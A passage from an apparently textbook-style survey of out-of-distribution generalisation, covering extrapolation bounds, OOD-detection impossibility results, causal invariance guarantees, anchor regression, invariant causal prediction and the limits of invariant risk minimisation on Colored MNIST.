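In the examples so far, the learner had unlabelled inputs from the test environment. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, consider a learner that has data from only one range of inputs, which they call a window, and must predict outside it. They ask whether such a learner could distinguish two smooth processes that nearly agree inside the window.

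One example uses the functions x² and 4ˣ⁻¹, which both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and stay close in between. At x = 10, the first is 100 and the second is 262,144.

Suppose the typical difference between two such processes on the window is ε, as a root mean square. The learner has n observations, each with independent normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that for any procedure that picks one of the two processes from these data,

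probability of picking correctly ≤ Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

for at least one of the processes, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The bound covers cross-validation, training error and any other criterion that uses only data from the window.

To prove the bound, it is enough to bound the average of the two success probabilities, since the lower one cannot exceed it. For fixed inputs, the n observations form a point in n-dimensional space, scattered by noise around one of two centres. The best procedure picks the nearer centre, which is correct with probability Φ(S/2σ), where S is the distance between the centres. S² is the sum of the squared differences at the n inputs, and its average over random inputs is at most nε². Because Φ(√v/2σ) rises more slowly as v grows, averaging over random inputs cannot raise the success probability above its value at v = nε², which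 is the bound.

The main example compares the sine function with a polynomial that approximates it,

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880.

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial typically differ by 0.0016. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, no procedure can guarantee more than a 60% chance of identifying which one generated the data from 1,000 observations. The limit reaches 95% only at about 42,000 observations. Yet at 3π, outside this range, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

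The bound weakens as data accumulate, and it rules nothing out if there is no noise. Data from the window can therefore separate two processes that nearly agree there, given enough observations. If the processes agree exactly in the window, as in the example of the photographs with a red pixel, ε is zero and the limit stays at 50% for any number of observations.

### What decides the prediction outside the window

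Aguilar and colleagues then trained neural networks on the sine function between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. One network received x as input, and an identical network received sin x and cos x, known as Fourier features. The error is the average absolute mistake as a percentage of the average absolute value of the function, so always answering 0 would give an error of 100%.

| Model | Input | Error inside the window | Error outside the window |
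|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Neural network | sin x and cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | sin x and cos x | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | Past values only | Not reported | 8.9% |
| TimesFM | Past values with Fourier features | Not reported | 1.0% |

TabPFN is a pretrained model for tables, and TimesFM is a pretrained model for time series. Their weights stayed the same throughout, so only the input format can account for the improvement.

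Fourier features work because they place every x on a circle. As x goes from π to 3π, it passes through the same points on the circle as it did during training, so the network's inputs stay within the range it was trained on. The result is less surprising than it looks, since one of the features is the target function itself. The features also make the network's predictions repeat, whether or not the true function does. If the true function is the polynomial instead of the sine, the same predictions have an error of 99.8%.

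TimesFM appears to have learned a bias towards repeating patterns during pretraining. When given values from the polynomial, it continued them as a sine wave, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial.

The sine experiment had no noise, so the bound does not apply to it, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested whether data from the window could identify the right features in practice. Over 300 trials, cross-validation chose among Fourier features, x itself and polynomials of degree 7 and 9. It picked the Fourier features in 81.3% of trials and a polynomial in the rest. Choosing the features with the lowest error on a narrow strip of data just outside the window picked the Fourier features every time. This works because the candidates' predictions start to diverge there, but it requires some labelled data from outside the window.

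Good features are not always enough. For x², taking logarithms of the input and the output turns the curve into a straight line. When trained on these logarithms for x between 1 and 2 and tested between 2 and 10, a linear model had an error of 3.2%, a neural network 83.3% and TabPFN 85.4%. Unlike Fourier features, logarithms do not bring the test inputs back into the training range, so the model must also continue the straight line beyond that range.

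Real astronomical data gave a similar result. The researchers trained models to predict the orbital periods of 1,881 planets close to their stars and tested them on 481 planets further out. A neural network given the orbit's size and the star's mass had an error of 79.0%, and a neural network given the logarithms of those quantities had an error of 60.9%. A linear model given the logarithms had an error of 3.8%, because Kepler's third law is linear in logarithms.

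A partly correct assumption can give worse results than no assumption. In an artificial problem with four repeating inputs that interact, using Fourier features for only some of the inputs gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60 outside the window, compared with 0.35 without Fourier features. In another test, setting the features' frequency 10% too low gave a lower error inside the window than the correct frequency did (0.004 against 0.008), but an error about thirty times higher outside it.

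### How this differs from no free lunch

Wolpert's theorem averages over all possible target functions, so it no longer applies if we assume that the target is smooth or belongs to a class with finite VC dimension. Aguilar and colleagues need only two candidate functions, the sine and the polynomial, both of which are smooth and have short formulas. Restricting the hypothesis class does not avoid this result as long as both functions remain in it.

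Observations from outside the window can soon distinguish the sine from the polynomial, but under Wolpert's uniform average they would give no information about unobserved inputs. More observations inside the window weaken the two-process bound, while Wolpert's average stays at 1/2 for any number of examples.

Assuming that the function always stays between −1 and 1 would exclude the polynomial. Both functions stay roughly within that range on the window, so this is an assumption about what happens outside it. The insurer's assumption that one rule fits both sides of the street also goes beyond the observed data. Similar impossibility results exist for predictions about interventions.

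### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A more cautious system could recognise unfamiliar inputs and decline to answer. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove a no-free-lunch theorem for this task too. The detector trains only on familiar inputs, then has to separate familiar from unfamiliar ones in a mixture. If arbitrarily large sets of inputs could divide into familiar and unfamiliar in every possible way, with any probabilities within each group, then no fixed number of training examples guarantees a nearly optimal detector in all cases.

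Assuming that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap does not help. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except that one number never occurs, and every unfamiliar input is that number. Any number missing from the training sample could be the unfamiliar one. A detector that accepts all the missing numbers therefore accepts every unfamiliar input, while one that rejects them all rejects nearly every new familiar input.

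Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a fraction α of test inputs are unfamiliar and non-overlap is the only assumption, no detector can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α). For α = 10%, this bound is 9%, compared with an error of 10% for a detector that accepts every input.

A detector can identify unfamiliar inputs if they always lie at least some known distance from familiar ones. It can accept everything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. This works with enough training examples, but a fixed sample size is enough for all cases only if the familiar inputs lie within a region of limited size. A known limit on how sharply either group's probability density can change has a similar effect, provided that the groups do not overlap.

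Other plausible assumptions fail. One is that the familiar inputs form a convex region, meaning that any point between two familiar inputs is also familiar. This is enough when inputs have one feature but not when they have two, because nearly all familiar inputs might lie on the rim of a disc. A polygon drawn through any finite number of points on the rim misses almost all the other points on it.

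Detectors often work well on standard tests. Garov and Chaudhuri think this may be because real data have favourable properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but they leave the question of how practical methods relate to their theory for future work.

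## Stable causal mechanisms as the basis for a guarantee

An insurer who assumes that one rule fits both sides of a street needs a reason to believe it. From about 2012, causality researchers began to offer machine learning a general reason for such assumptions. They treat a distribution shift as an intervention that replaces one or more of the mechanisms that produce the data and leaves the others unchanged. A predictor that relies only on the unchanged mechanisms can then keep working even when the training and test distributions are far apart.

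### From economics to machine learning

The idea is older than machine learning. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who assumed that changing one equation in a model of the economy leaves the others unchanged. For example, a tax on flour changes how much bread bakers offer at each price, but not how much customers buy at each price. Haavelmo set out this approach at length in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Kawalec reports that Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of structural causal models, credits Haavelmo with reading such equations as hypothetical experiments. On this reading, economists can use them to answer questions about untried policies.

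Another economist, Herbert Simon, used the same idea to decide which variable is the cause. By his criterion, the true causal order is the one that survives the right sort of intervention. For example, the order from altitude to temperature survives when people move a town uphill. Pearl later discussed the stability of mechanisms at length, calling it autonomy.

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) worked out what stable causal mechanisms mean for learning from data. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), the work began with the intuition that causal mechanisms, and any classifier built on them, should remain valid under covariate shift. The researchers then noticed that many classifiers instead predict a cause from its effects.

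### Independent causal mechanisms

The general assumption, called the "principle of independent causal mechanisms", is that separate mechanisms generate a system's variables and that none of these mechanisms influences or gives information about any other.

If mechanisms don't influence each other, somebody can change one without changing the rest. For example, if Austrians had built their towns higher up, the air at each altitude would be the same temperature. If mechanisms also contain no information about each other, nobody could learn how fast temperature falls with height from a complete list of Austrian altitudes. Schölkopf and colleagues make this precise by writing each mechanism as a string of bits. Two mechanisms are independent if compressing their strings together saves no space over compressing them separately.

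The variables themselves can still be strongly dependent, as altitude and temperature are. The principle concerns the rules that produce them.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

When the input causes the label, the principle gives a reason to expect covariate shift, because a change in the distribution of inputs is no reason to think that P(y | x) has changed. The 2012 paper's example is a program that predicts from a genetic sequence how a cell will splice it, cutting out some pieces and joining the rest. Sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery may be the same. Even if P(y | x) stays the same, the learned rule may need adjusting, because a learner with limited data may choose a simple function that fits well where training inputs are common and badly where test inputs are common.

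The principle also implies that unlabelled inputs from the training distribution do not help when the input causes the label, since they give information only about P(x), but that they can help when the label causes the input. Results from three earlier studies supported this prediction.

In many familiar tasks, the label causes the input. When someone writes a 7, their intention to write that digit produces the image. The stable mechanism is then P(x | y), and P(y | x) changes whenever the labels become more or less common. In the invented countries with low and high towns, altitude causes frost, and a frosty day was more likely to indicate a high town in the second country because it had more high towns.

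If only the share of high towns has changed, the learner can correct for this without labels from the second country. In winter, frost occurs on 10% of days in low towns, 60% in high towns, and 35% across the second country as a whole. If a fraction q of its towns are high, then 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.35, so q is one half. Bayes' rule then gives the correct 86% probability that a frosty day comes from a high town.

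However, the second country might have as few high towns as the first but be colder. If one town in ten is high and the frost rates are 30% in low towns and 80% in high ones, 35% of days are again frosty, but only 23% of frosty days come from high towns. A learner cannot distinguish the two cases from weather records alone, so Schölkopf and colleagues have it first decide which of the two mechanisms has changed.

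Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, argue that predicting causes from effects is also harder because a simple mechanism can have a complicated or unstable inverse. They suggest running the mechanism forwards instead. To classify a photograph of a cat, a program could render images of many objects from many angles until one matches the photograph, then return that object's name. This would work under any distribution of objects, but it requires a correct model of the mechanism and an efficient way to search.

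### The guarantee and its premises

Suppose now that the label Y is a number and that risk means the average squared error. Let C be the direct causes of Y and N all the other features. The causal predictor ignores N and returns the average value of Y for the given values of the causes:

f(c) = E[Y | C = c].

The central result is that, under the following premises, no other predictor has a lower worst-case risk.

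- The features include every direct cause of Y, and the noise in Y's equation is independent of those causes.
- Y's own mechanism, including the distribution of its noise, is the same in training and in every test environment.
- Interventions of any kind and strength can occur on all the other variables.
- The learner knows which features are the causes, and knows f at every value that the causes take in a test environment.

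In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues proved a version of this for any set of features whose relation to Y stays the same. The main example is the set of Y's direct causes. The proof compares the causal predictor f with any other predictor h, which may use all the features.

Because interventions can be of any kind, for any test environment Q there is another environment, Q′, in which the causes have the same joint distribution but all the other features are random noise unrelated to Y or its causes. Since Y's mechanism is the same in both, f has the same risk in Q′ as in Q. In Q′, the features in N carry no information about Y, and f is the best possible predictor of Y from the causes, so the risk of h is at least as high as that of f. Since this holds for every Q, the worst-case risk of h cannot be lower than that of f.

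If the noise is added to a function of the causes, the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment, equal to the variance of the noise. The theorem guarantees that no other predictor has a lower worst-case risk, but the causal predictor may still be inaccurate because that variance may be large.

The guarantee depends heavily on its premises. Data from several training environments can show whether a relation is stable among those environments, but not whether it will hold in the next one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the relation will hold there, and doubt that any non-trivial guarantee is possible without an assumption like it. *Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) makes a similar point about causal inference as a whole, which is that nobody can draw causal conclusions from observational data without accepting some assumptions that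 the data cannot refute. Hume's question about bread therefore remains, but it now applies to only one mechanism, and the distribution of every other variable can change by any amount.

The last premise leaves two further problems implicit: finding the causes and predicting at values outside the training support. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues avoid the second problem by assuming that the relation is linear. If a hidden variable affects both Y and its observed causes, the first premise fails and E[Y | C = c] can change under intervention.

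Judging a predictor by its worst case makes most sense when somebody has a reason to exploit it. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give the example of a car insurer whose premiums depend on a car's safety features and its colour, both of which correlate with claims. Customers who want a lower premium may add safety features, which reduces their chance of a claim, or choose another colour, which does not. An insurer that bases premiums only on the causes of claims loses nothing when customers choose a different colour.

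### One cause and one effect

A model with three variables shows what the guarantee is worth. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

X₁ := N₁

Y := X₁ + N₂

X₂ := gY + N₃.

The three noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The number g is part of the mechanism of X₂ and can differ between environments. In training, g is 1.

X₁ and X₂ are then two equally noisy measurements of Y, so the best predictor is their average, (X₁ + X₂)/2, with an error of 0.5. The causal predictor is X₁ alone, and its error is 1. In an environment with a different g, the average has an error of

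(g² − 3g + 3)/2,

while the error of X₁ stays at 1. The last column of the table gives the error of the best predictor for somebody who knows the new value of g.

| g | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | X₁ alone | Best predictor if g is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 (training) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
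| 10 | 36.5 | 1 | 0.01 |

At g = −1, X₂ is as informative as it was in training, but its relationship with the target is reversed, so the average of X₁ and X₂ makes large errors. At g = 10, X₂ is far more informative than in training, yet the average makes even larger errors. The average has lower error than X₁ alone for every g between about 0.38 and 2.62, and its error at g = 1.5 is even lower than in training.

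### Unbounded and bounded changes

Any linear predictor aX₁ + bX₂ has the error

(1 − a − bg)² + (1 − bg)² + b².

If b is not zero, this grows without limit as g does. When g can take any value, only predictors that ignore X₂ have a finite worst-case risk, and the best of these is X₁.

The guarantee can hold even when the changes are bounded. At g = 0, the error is (1 − a)² + 1 + b², which is at least 1 and equals 1 only for X₁ alone. So if g = 0 is among the possible environments, no linear predictor has a lower worst-case error than X₁, however narrow the range of g. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that the causal function minimises worst-case risk if the set of interventions includes one that makes the features independent of the unobserved influences on Y.

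But if g has a known upper limit and a known lower limit above zero, X₁ does not have the lowest worst-case error. For g between 0.5 and 2, the average has a worst-case error of 0.875, compared with 1 for X₁. Even for g between 0.1 and 10, adding a little of the effect reduces the worst-case error slightly, to about 0.993 for X₁ + 0.05X₂. If nothing changes from the training environment, the causal predictor's error is twice that of the average.

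These gains depend on getting the range right. Christiansen and colleagues show that a predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over one set of interventions has a worst-case risk no higher than the causal function's on any subset of it. Outside the original set, it can do worse. Someone who chose the average expecting g to stay between 0.5 and 2 would have an error of 3.5 instead of 1 if g turned out to be −1.

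An analyst might care about average performance over future environments rather than the worst case. Suppose g varies at random around a mean of 1, with standard deviation s. The expected error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 is (1 + s²)/2, so it beats the causal predictor on average as long as s is below 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues studied a model of this form, comparing the causal predictor with least squares on the pooled training data. When the coefficient varies around zero, the causal predictor is never worse on average. When the mean is not zero, it is guaranteed to do better only if the coefficient varies enough.

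### Effects that nobody changes

X₂ is a risky feature only because its mechanism can change. If interventions affect X₁ but never X₂, then g stays at 1 and the average has an error of 0.5 in every environment. Leaving out X₂ would then double the error without making the predictor more robust.

Kühne and colleagues analyse this case using a set of features called the stable blanket, which contains the direct causes of Y, the direct effects of Y that interventions cannot disturb, and the other direct causes of those effects. An intervention disturbs an effect if it replaces the mechanism of that effect or of another direct effect of Y upstream of it. The relation between Y and the stable blanket is the same in every environment, and a predictor that uses the whole blanket always has risk no higher than that of the causal predictor.

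The predictor based on the stable blanket does not always have the lowest worst-case error. Suppose Y is a fair coin toss, worth 0 or 1, and a sensor reports it. One sensor setting is always right and the other is wrong 10% of the time. People can choose the setting however they like, even after seeing the coin. The stable blanket is empty because the coin has no causes to measure and the sensor's report depends on a setting that people control. A predictor based on it therefore always answers ½, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Predicting 0.9 when the sensor reports 1, and 0.1 when it reports 0, gives a mean squared error of at most 0.09, whichever settings people choose.

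This does not contradict the guarantee for causal prediction, which assumes that interventions can act on every variable except Y, whereas here they cannot break the sensor. Kühne and colleagues show that the stable blanket has the lowest worst-case risk if interventions are strong enough to remove any extra information in the excluded features.

### Anchor regression

In practice, a user may expect later shifts to resemble those in the training data but to be somewhat larger. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, designed a method for this case. An anchor is a variable that affects the system from outside, such as the laboratory batch or hospital from which an example came. When the anchor simply labels the environment, the method chooses the linear predictor that minimises

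Σ wₑσₑ² + γ Σ wₑμₑ²,

in the form given by Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*. The sums run over the training environments, and wₑ is the share of the data from environment e. The predictor's residuals, the true values minus the predicted ones, have mean μₑ and variance σₑ² in that environment. The user chooses γ, which sets the penalty for predictions that are too high in some environments and too low in others.

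To see the effect of γ, keep g at 1 and let the environments differ by a constant added to the effect, so that X₂ := Y + s + N₃. The training data come in equal parts from an environment with s = 1 and one with s = −1. The best weights on X₁ and X₂ always add up to 1, so the predictor has the form (1 − b)X₁ + bX₂. Its residuals have variance (1 − b)² + b² in each environment, and means of −b and b. Anchor regression therefore minimises

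(1 − b)² + b² + γb²,

which gives b = 1/(2 + γ). The table shows the resulting errors in new environments with different shifts.

| γ | Predictor | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½X₁ + ½X₂ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 6.75 |
| 1 | ⅔X₁ + ⅓X₂ | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 3.33 |
| 4 | ⅚X₁ + ⅙X₂ | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.42 |
| Unlimited | X₁ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

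With γ = 0, the method removes the differences between environments before fitting and returns the average from the earlier example. With γ = 1, it is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. As γ increases, its solution approaches the causal predictor.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that the quantity being minimised equals the worst-case risk over a particular set of shifts, which in this example includes all shifts up to √γ times as large as those in training. For γ = 4, the limit is s = 2, where the error is 0.83, and no other linear predictor has a lower worst-case error over that range. The causal predictor is better only when the shift exceeds about 3.2. The theorem applies to linear systems in which environments differ by added constants, so it does not cover a change in g.

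The choice of γ is an assumption about how large future shifts will be. The training environments also matter, because the method protects only against shifts in directions that occurred in training. Suppose Y has another effect, X₃ := Y + noise, which was not shifted in the training data. As γ grows, the weight on X₂ goes to zero, but X₃ keeps its weight and the predictor approaches (X₁ + X₃)/2. This predictor is a good choice only if nothing ever disturbs X₃. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives another case in which anchor regression does not reach the causal coefficients, however large γ becomes.

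If the shifts affect Y itself, the causal predictor may be the wrong goal. Suppose X₂'s mechanism stays fixed and a constant t is added to Y. X₁ does not change, so the causal predictor's error is 1 + t². X₂ shifts with Y, so the average of X₁ and X₂ has an error of 0.5 + t²/4, which is lower for every t. If t = 1 in one training environment and t = −1 in the other, anchor regression gives X₂ a weight of (1 + γ)/(2 + γ), and as γ grows it comes to rely on X₂ alone. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example with shifts in a hidden variable, where ordinary least squares and anchor regression both have lower error than the true causal coefficient at every size of shift.

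Jakobsen noticed that, on finite data, anchor regression coincides with K-class estimators, which economists had used since the 1950s to estimate causal coefficients. Jakobsen's thesis includes a proof that these estimators also minimise worst-case risk over bounded interventions on variables outside the system.

One weakness of anchor regression is that a single γ enlarges the protected range in every direction. In an example by Londschien, 90% of the training data come from environments that shift one feature by 1 in either direction, and the other 10% from environments that shift a second feature by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both features. Anchor regression needs γ = 10 to cover the rare shifts, which also protects against shifts of 3 in the first feature, although no training environment shifted it by more than 1. Londschien's alternative penalises the average of μₑ² over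 only the worst environments, here the worst 10%. It covers the rare shifts with γ = 1, so it can give up less accuracy in the common environments.

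## Learning which relations are stable from several environments

The guarantee for causal prediction is useful only if we know which features cause the label, and in most applications nobody has a reliable causal graph (a diagram with an arrow from each variable to its direct effects). Data from several environments might make up for the missing graph. A relation that differs between two hospitals or two countries is not a stable mechanism, so a learner could find the stable relations by ruling out those that differ.

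### Testing every subset of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. They assume that some set of features S\* has the same relation to Y in every environment:

Y = g(features in S\*, noise),

where the function g and the distribution of the noise never change, and the noise is independent of the features in S\*. The direct causes of Y form such a set if no intervention acts on Y itself and no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. Everything else about the features may vary, and the user does not need to know which variables the interventions acted on.

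The procedure has three steps.

1. Test each subset of the features, including the empty one, for a constant relation to Y. In the linear version, this means checking that a regression of Y on the subset has the same weights and the same spread of residuals in every environment.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Return the features that belong to every remaining subset.

The earlier model with one cause and one effect shows why the last step is needed. In it, X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂ through X₂ := gY + N₃. The table gives the test results with unlimited data for two pairs of environments.

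| Subset | Variance of X₁ rises from 1 to 3 | g rises from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No features | Fails: variance of Y goes from 2 to 4 | Passes |
| X₁ | Passes | Passes |
| X₂ | Fails: weight goes from 2/3 to 4/5 | Fails: weight goes from 2/3 to 4/9 |
| X₁ and X₂ | Passes | Fails: weights go from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/5 and 2/5 |
| Output | X₁ | Empty |

In the first pair, the subset {X₁, X₂} passes because the mechanism of X₂ has not changed, so nothing in the data shows that X₂ is risky. Taking the intersection of the passing subsets removes X₂. In the second pair, the change in g exposes X₂, but the distribution of Y is the same in both environments, so the empty subset passes and the output is empty. The output is also empty when there is only one environment, or when the environments are too similar for the tests to tell apart.

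Suppose each test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a subset that really does have a constant relation to Y. Peters and colleagues prove that, with at least 95% probability, every feature in the output belongs to S\*. The output is the intersection of the subsets that pass, so if S\* passes, the output cannot contain anything outside S\*. The guarantee therefore requires only the test of S\* to be correct, however many subsets there are.

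The guarantee limits false claims that a feature is a cause but not missed causes, so an empty output always satisfies it. The output can also be empty because every subset failed, for example if an intervention changed Y's own mechanism or if the true relation is not linear.

What changes between the environments matters more than their number. For linear systems with normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues show that the procedure finds all the causes if each feature undergoes a separate intervention in some environment. It also finds them from two environments if the second randomly disturbs the noise of all the features at once. An intervention on a single cause is usually enough if all the other causes directly affect it.

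They tested the method on yeast, using activity levels for 6,170 genes. One environment consisted of 160 ordinary samples, and the other of 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The method produced eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check against deletions it had not used, and six were correct. Random guesses would be right 9.2% of the time, and none of the existing methods in the comparison got more than two of its top eight pairs right.

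The number of subsets doubles with every added feature. In a study of 4,739 American school pupils, 13 features gave 8,192 subsets, of which 1,565 passed. A hundred features would give about 10³⁰ subsets, so in practice a user must first narrow the list of features by other means.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Images raise a further problem because no subset of the pixels corresponds to a cause such as an animal's shape. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning the stable features. In its example, a network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs where most cows stand on grass and most camels stand in deserts. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass and 90% are in another's, the difference suggests that a classifier should not rely on grass.

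Their method trains two functions together. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a predictor w turns those features into a prediction. With Rₑ for the risk in environment e, the objective is to

minimise Σ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over the training environments,

on the condition that, in each of these environments, no other predictor applied to Φ has a lower risk than w.

This is a two-level problem, because checking the condition for a single Φ means solving a separate minimisation in every environment. For squared error, the condition is that the average of Y given Φ(x) is the same in every environment where that value of Φ(x) occurs. This is less strict than the condition in invariant causal prediction. If the noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another, X₁ fails the earlier test on its residuals because their variance differs between environments, but it meets the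 new condition because its weight is still 1.

Solving the two-level problem exactly is rarely feasible, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. In this practical version, called IRMv1, Φ outputs the prediction itself and w is just the number 1. The method then minimises

Σ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative measures whether changing w, the common factor that multiplies all the predictions, would lower the risk in environment e. If it would, the penalty is positive. The user chooses λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training on the pooled data.

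Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear representations, a predictor that meets the condition in the training environments also meets it in all others if there are enough training environments and they differ enough. With d observed features and a representation that keeps r independent combinations of them, "enough" means more than d − r + d/r environments, or more than 100 when d = 100 and r = 10. They tried but failed to prove a similar theorem for nonlinear representations, though two environments were often enough in their experiments.

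### Colored MNIST

The best known of these experiments uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Images of the digits 0 to 4 start with the label 0, and images of 5 to 9 start with the label 1. The researchers then flipped the label of a random 25% of the images, so a classifier that uses only the digit can be right at most 75% of the time.

Next they coloured the images, red for label 1 and green for label 0, but deliberately gave the wrong colour to 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Colour alone therefore predicts the label with 80% and 90% accuracy in training, but only 10% in the test.

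| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using only the digit | 75% | 75% |

The network trained in the ordinary way relied mainly on colour and did far worse than chance in the test. The one trained with invariant risk minimisation came within about six percentage points of a network trained without the colours.

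The comparison was not quite fair, because Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for their own method partly by its accuracy in the test environment and set those for ordinary training arbitrarily, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings for both methods, using squared error. The new method still had clearly lower test error than ordinary training. But choosing the settings from the training environments alone would have produced a network with higher test error than one that always answers 0, halfway between the two labels (coded as −1 and 1).

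### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked when the method finds the stable features. In their model, the label is −1 or 1, and two groups of hidden features depend on it. The stable features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the average values of the spurious ones vary. The learner sees only a scrambled version of these features. It has unlimited data from each environment, so small samples cannot explain any failure.

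Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation on which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. "The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that the number of environments needed has a sharp threshold when the observed data are a linear mixture of stable and spurious features and the learned representation is also linear. If there are more training environments than spurious features, every useful solution that meets IRM's condition relies only on stable features, apart from exceptional cases. Otherwise, some solution that uses spurious features also meets the condition and has a lower training risk than the best stable predictor, so IRM prefers it.

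For example, suppose there is one stable feature, C, which averages 1 when the label is 1, and two spurious features, A and B. Each feature has independent noise of variance 1, and its average changes sign when the label is −1.

| Environment | Average of A | Average of B | Average of A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second training environment | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Possible third training environment | 1 | 1 | 2 |
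| Test environment | −3 | −1 | −4 |

A and B each vary between the first two environments, but their sum has exactly the same relation to the label in both. A predictor that combines C with A + B therefore meets the condition. In training it is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 84% for C alone, but in the test environment it is right only about 1% of the time.

The third training environment would expose the problem, because A + B has a different average there. No other weighted sum of A and B is stable across all three environments either. Each new environment adds an equation that a spurious combination has to satisfy. With two spurious features, three environments are enough to exclude every such combination.

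This is a failure of identifiability. More examples from the first two environments would not help, because those environments produce the same data whether A + B keeps its relation to the label in the next environment or reverses it. Photographs may well have hundreds of spurious features, but few data sets come from that many distinct environments.

### Rules that change away from the training data

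Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each environment would remove some of the wrong solutions in nonlinear problems too. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that is a counterexample. For each label in each training environment, they draw a ball around the typical values of the spurious features, making the balls large enough to hold nearly all the training data. Their predictor uses only the stable features inside the balls, but outside them it follows the rule that ordinary training would produce, which also uses the spurious features.

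On the training data, this predictor is almost the same as the ideal one. In one version of the bound, with 200 spurious features, the two differ on at most about one training example in 70 billion, so the gradient penalty is also tiny. But in a test environment whose spurious features are typically far from those in training, nearly all inputs fall outside the balls. If the spurious relations also reverse strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

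Here a few training examples do fall in the outside region, so the data contain a little information about it. If none could, the two predictors would be exactly indistinguishable, like the two rules for cats and dogs when every photograph has a red pixel. But the number of examples needed to tell the predictors apart grows exponentially with the number of spurious features, so this difference matters little in practice. Training environments that covered all the relevant conditions would solve the problem, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that ordinary training would then do just as well.

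### What the practical penalty misses

Kamath and colleagues found another weakness of the gradient penalty in a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two bits. The label is −1 or 1, and one bit represents the digit and the other the colour. In their example, the digit bit differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour bit differs from it 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

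The original two-level condition works here. Only two predictors satisfy it in the training environments. One always outputs 0, and the other outputs 0.8 or −0.8 depending on the digit. The second has lower risk, so the method would choose it.

However, the practical version produces a predictor that depends on colour, even with unlimited data and an unlimited λ. When the digit indicates label 1, the predictor outputs 0.96 if the colour also indicates label 1 and 0.29 if it does not. The table compares these outputs with the true average label.

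| Share of wrong colours | True average if the colour agrees (answer: 0.96) | True average if it disagrees (answer: 0.29) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 25% | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.00 | 0.98 |

In each of the three environments, one answer is higher than its true average and the other is lower. The penalty measures only whether multiplying all the answers by one number would improve them. It weights each error by how often it occurs and by the size of the answer, and the weighted errors cancel exactly, so the penalty is zero in every environment.

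Adding more environments of this kind does not remove the false solution. The cancellation condition is linear in the share of wrong colours, so a predictor that satisfies it for two different shares satisfies it for every share. Kamath and colleagues found that the practical method makes the same choice however many environments are added, provided each has less than 28% wrong colours.

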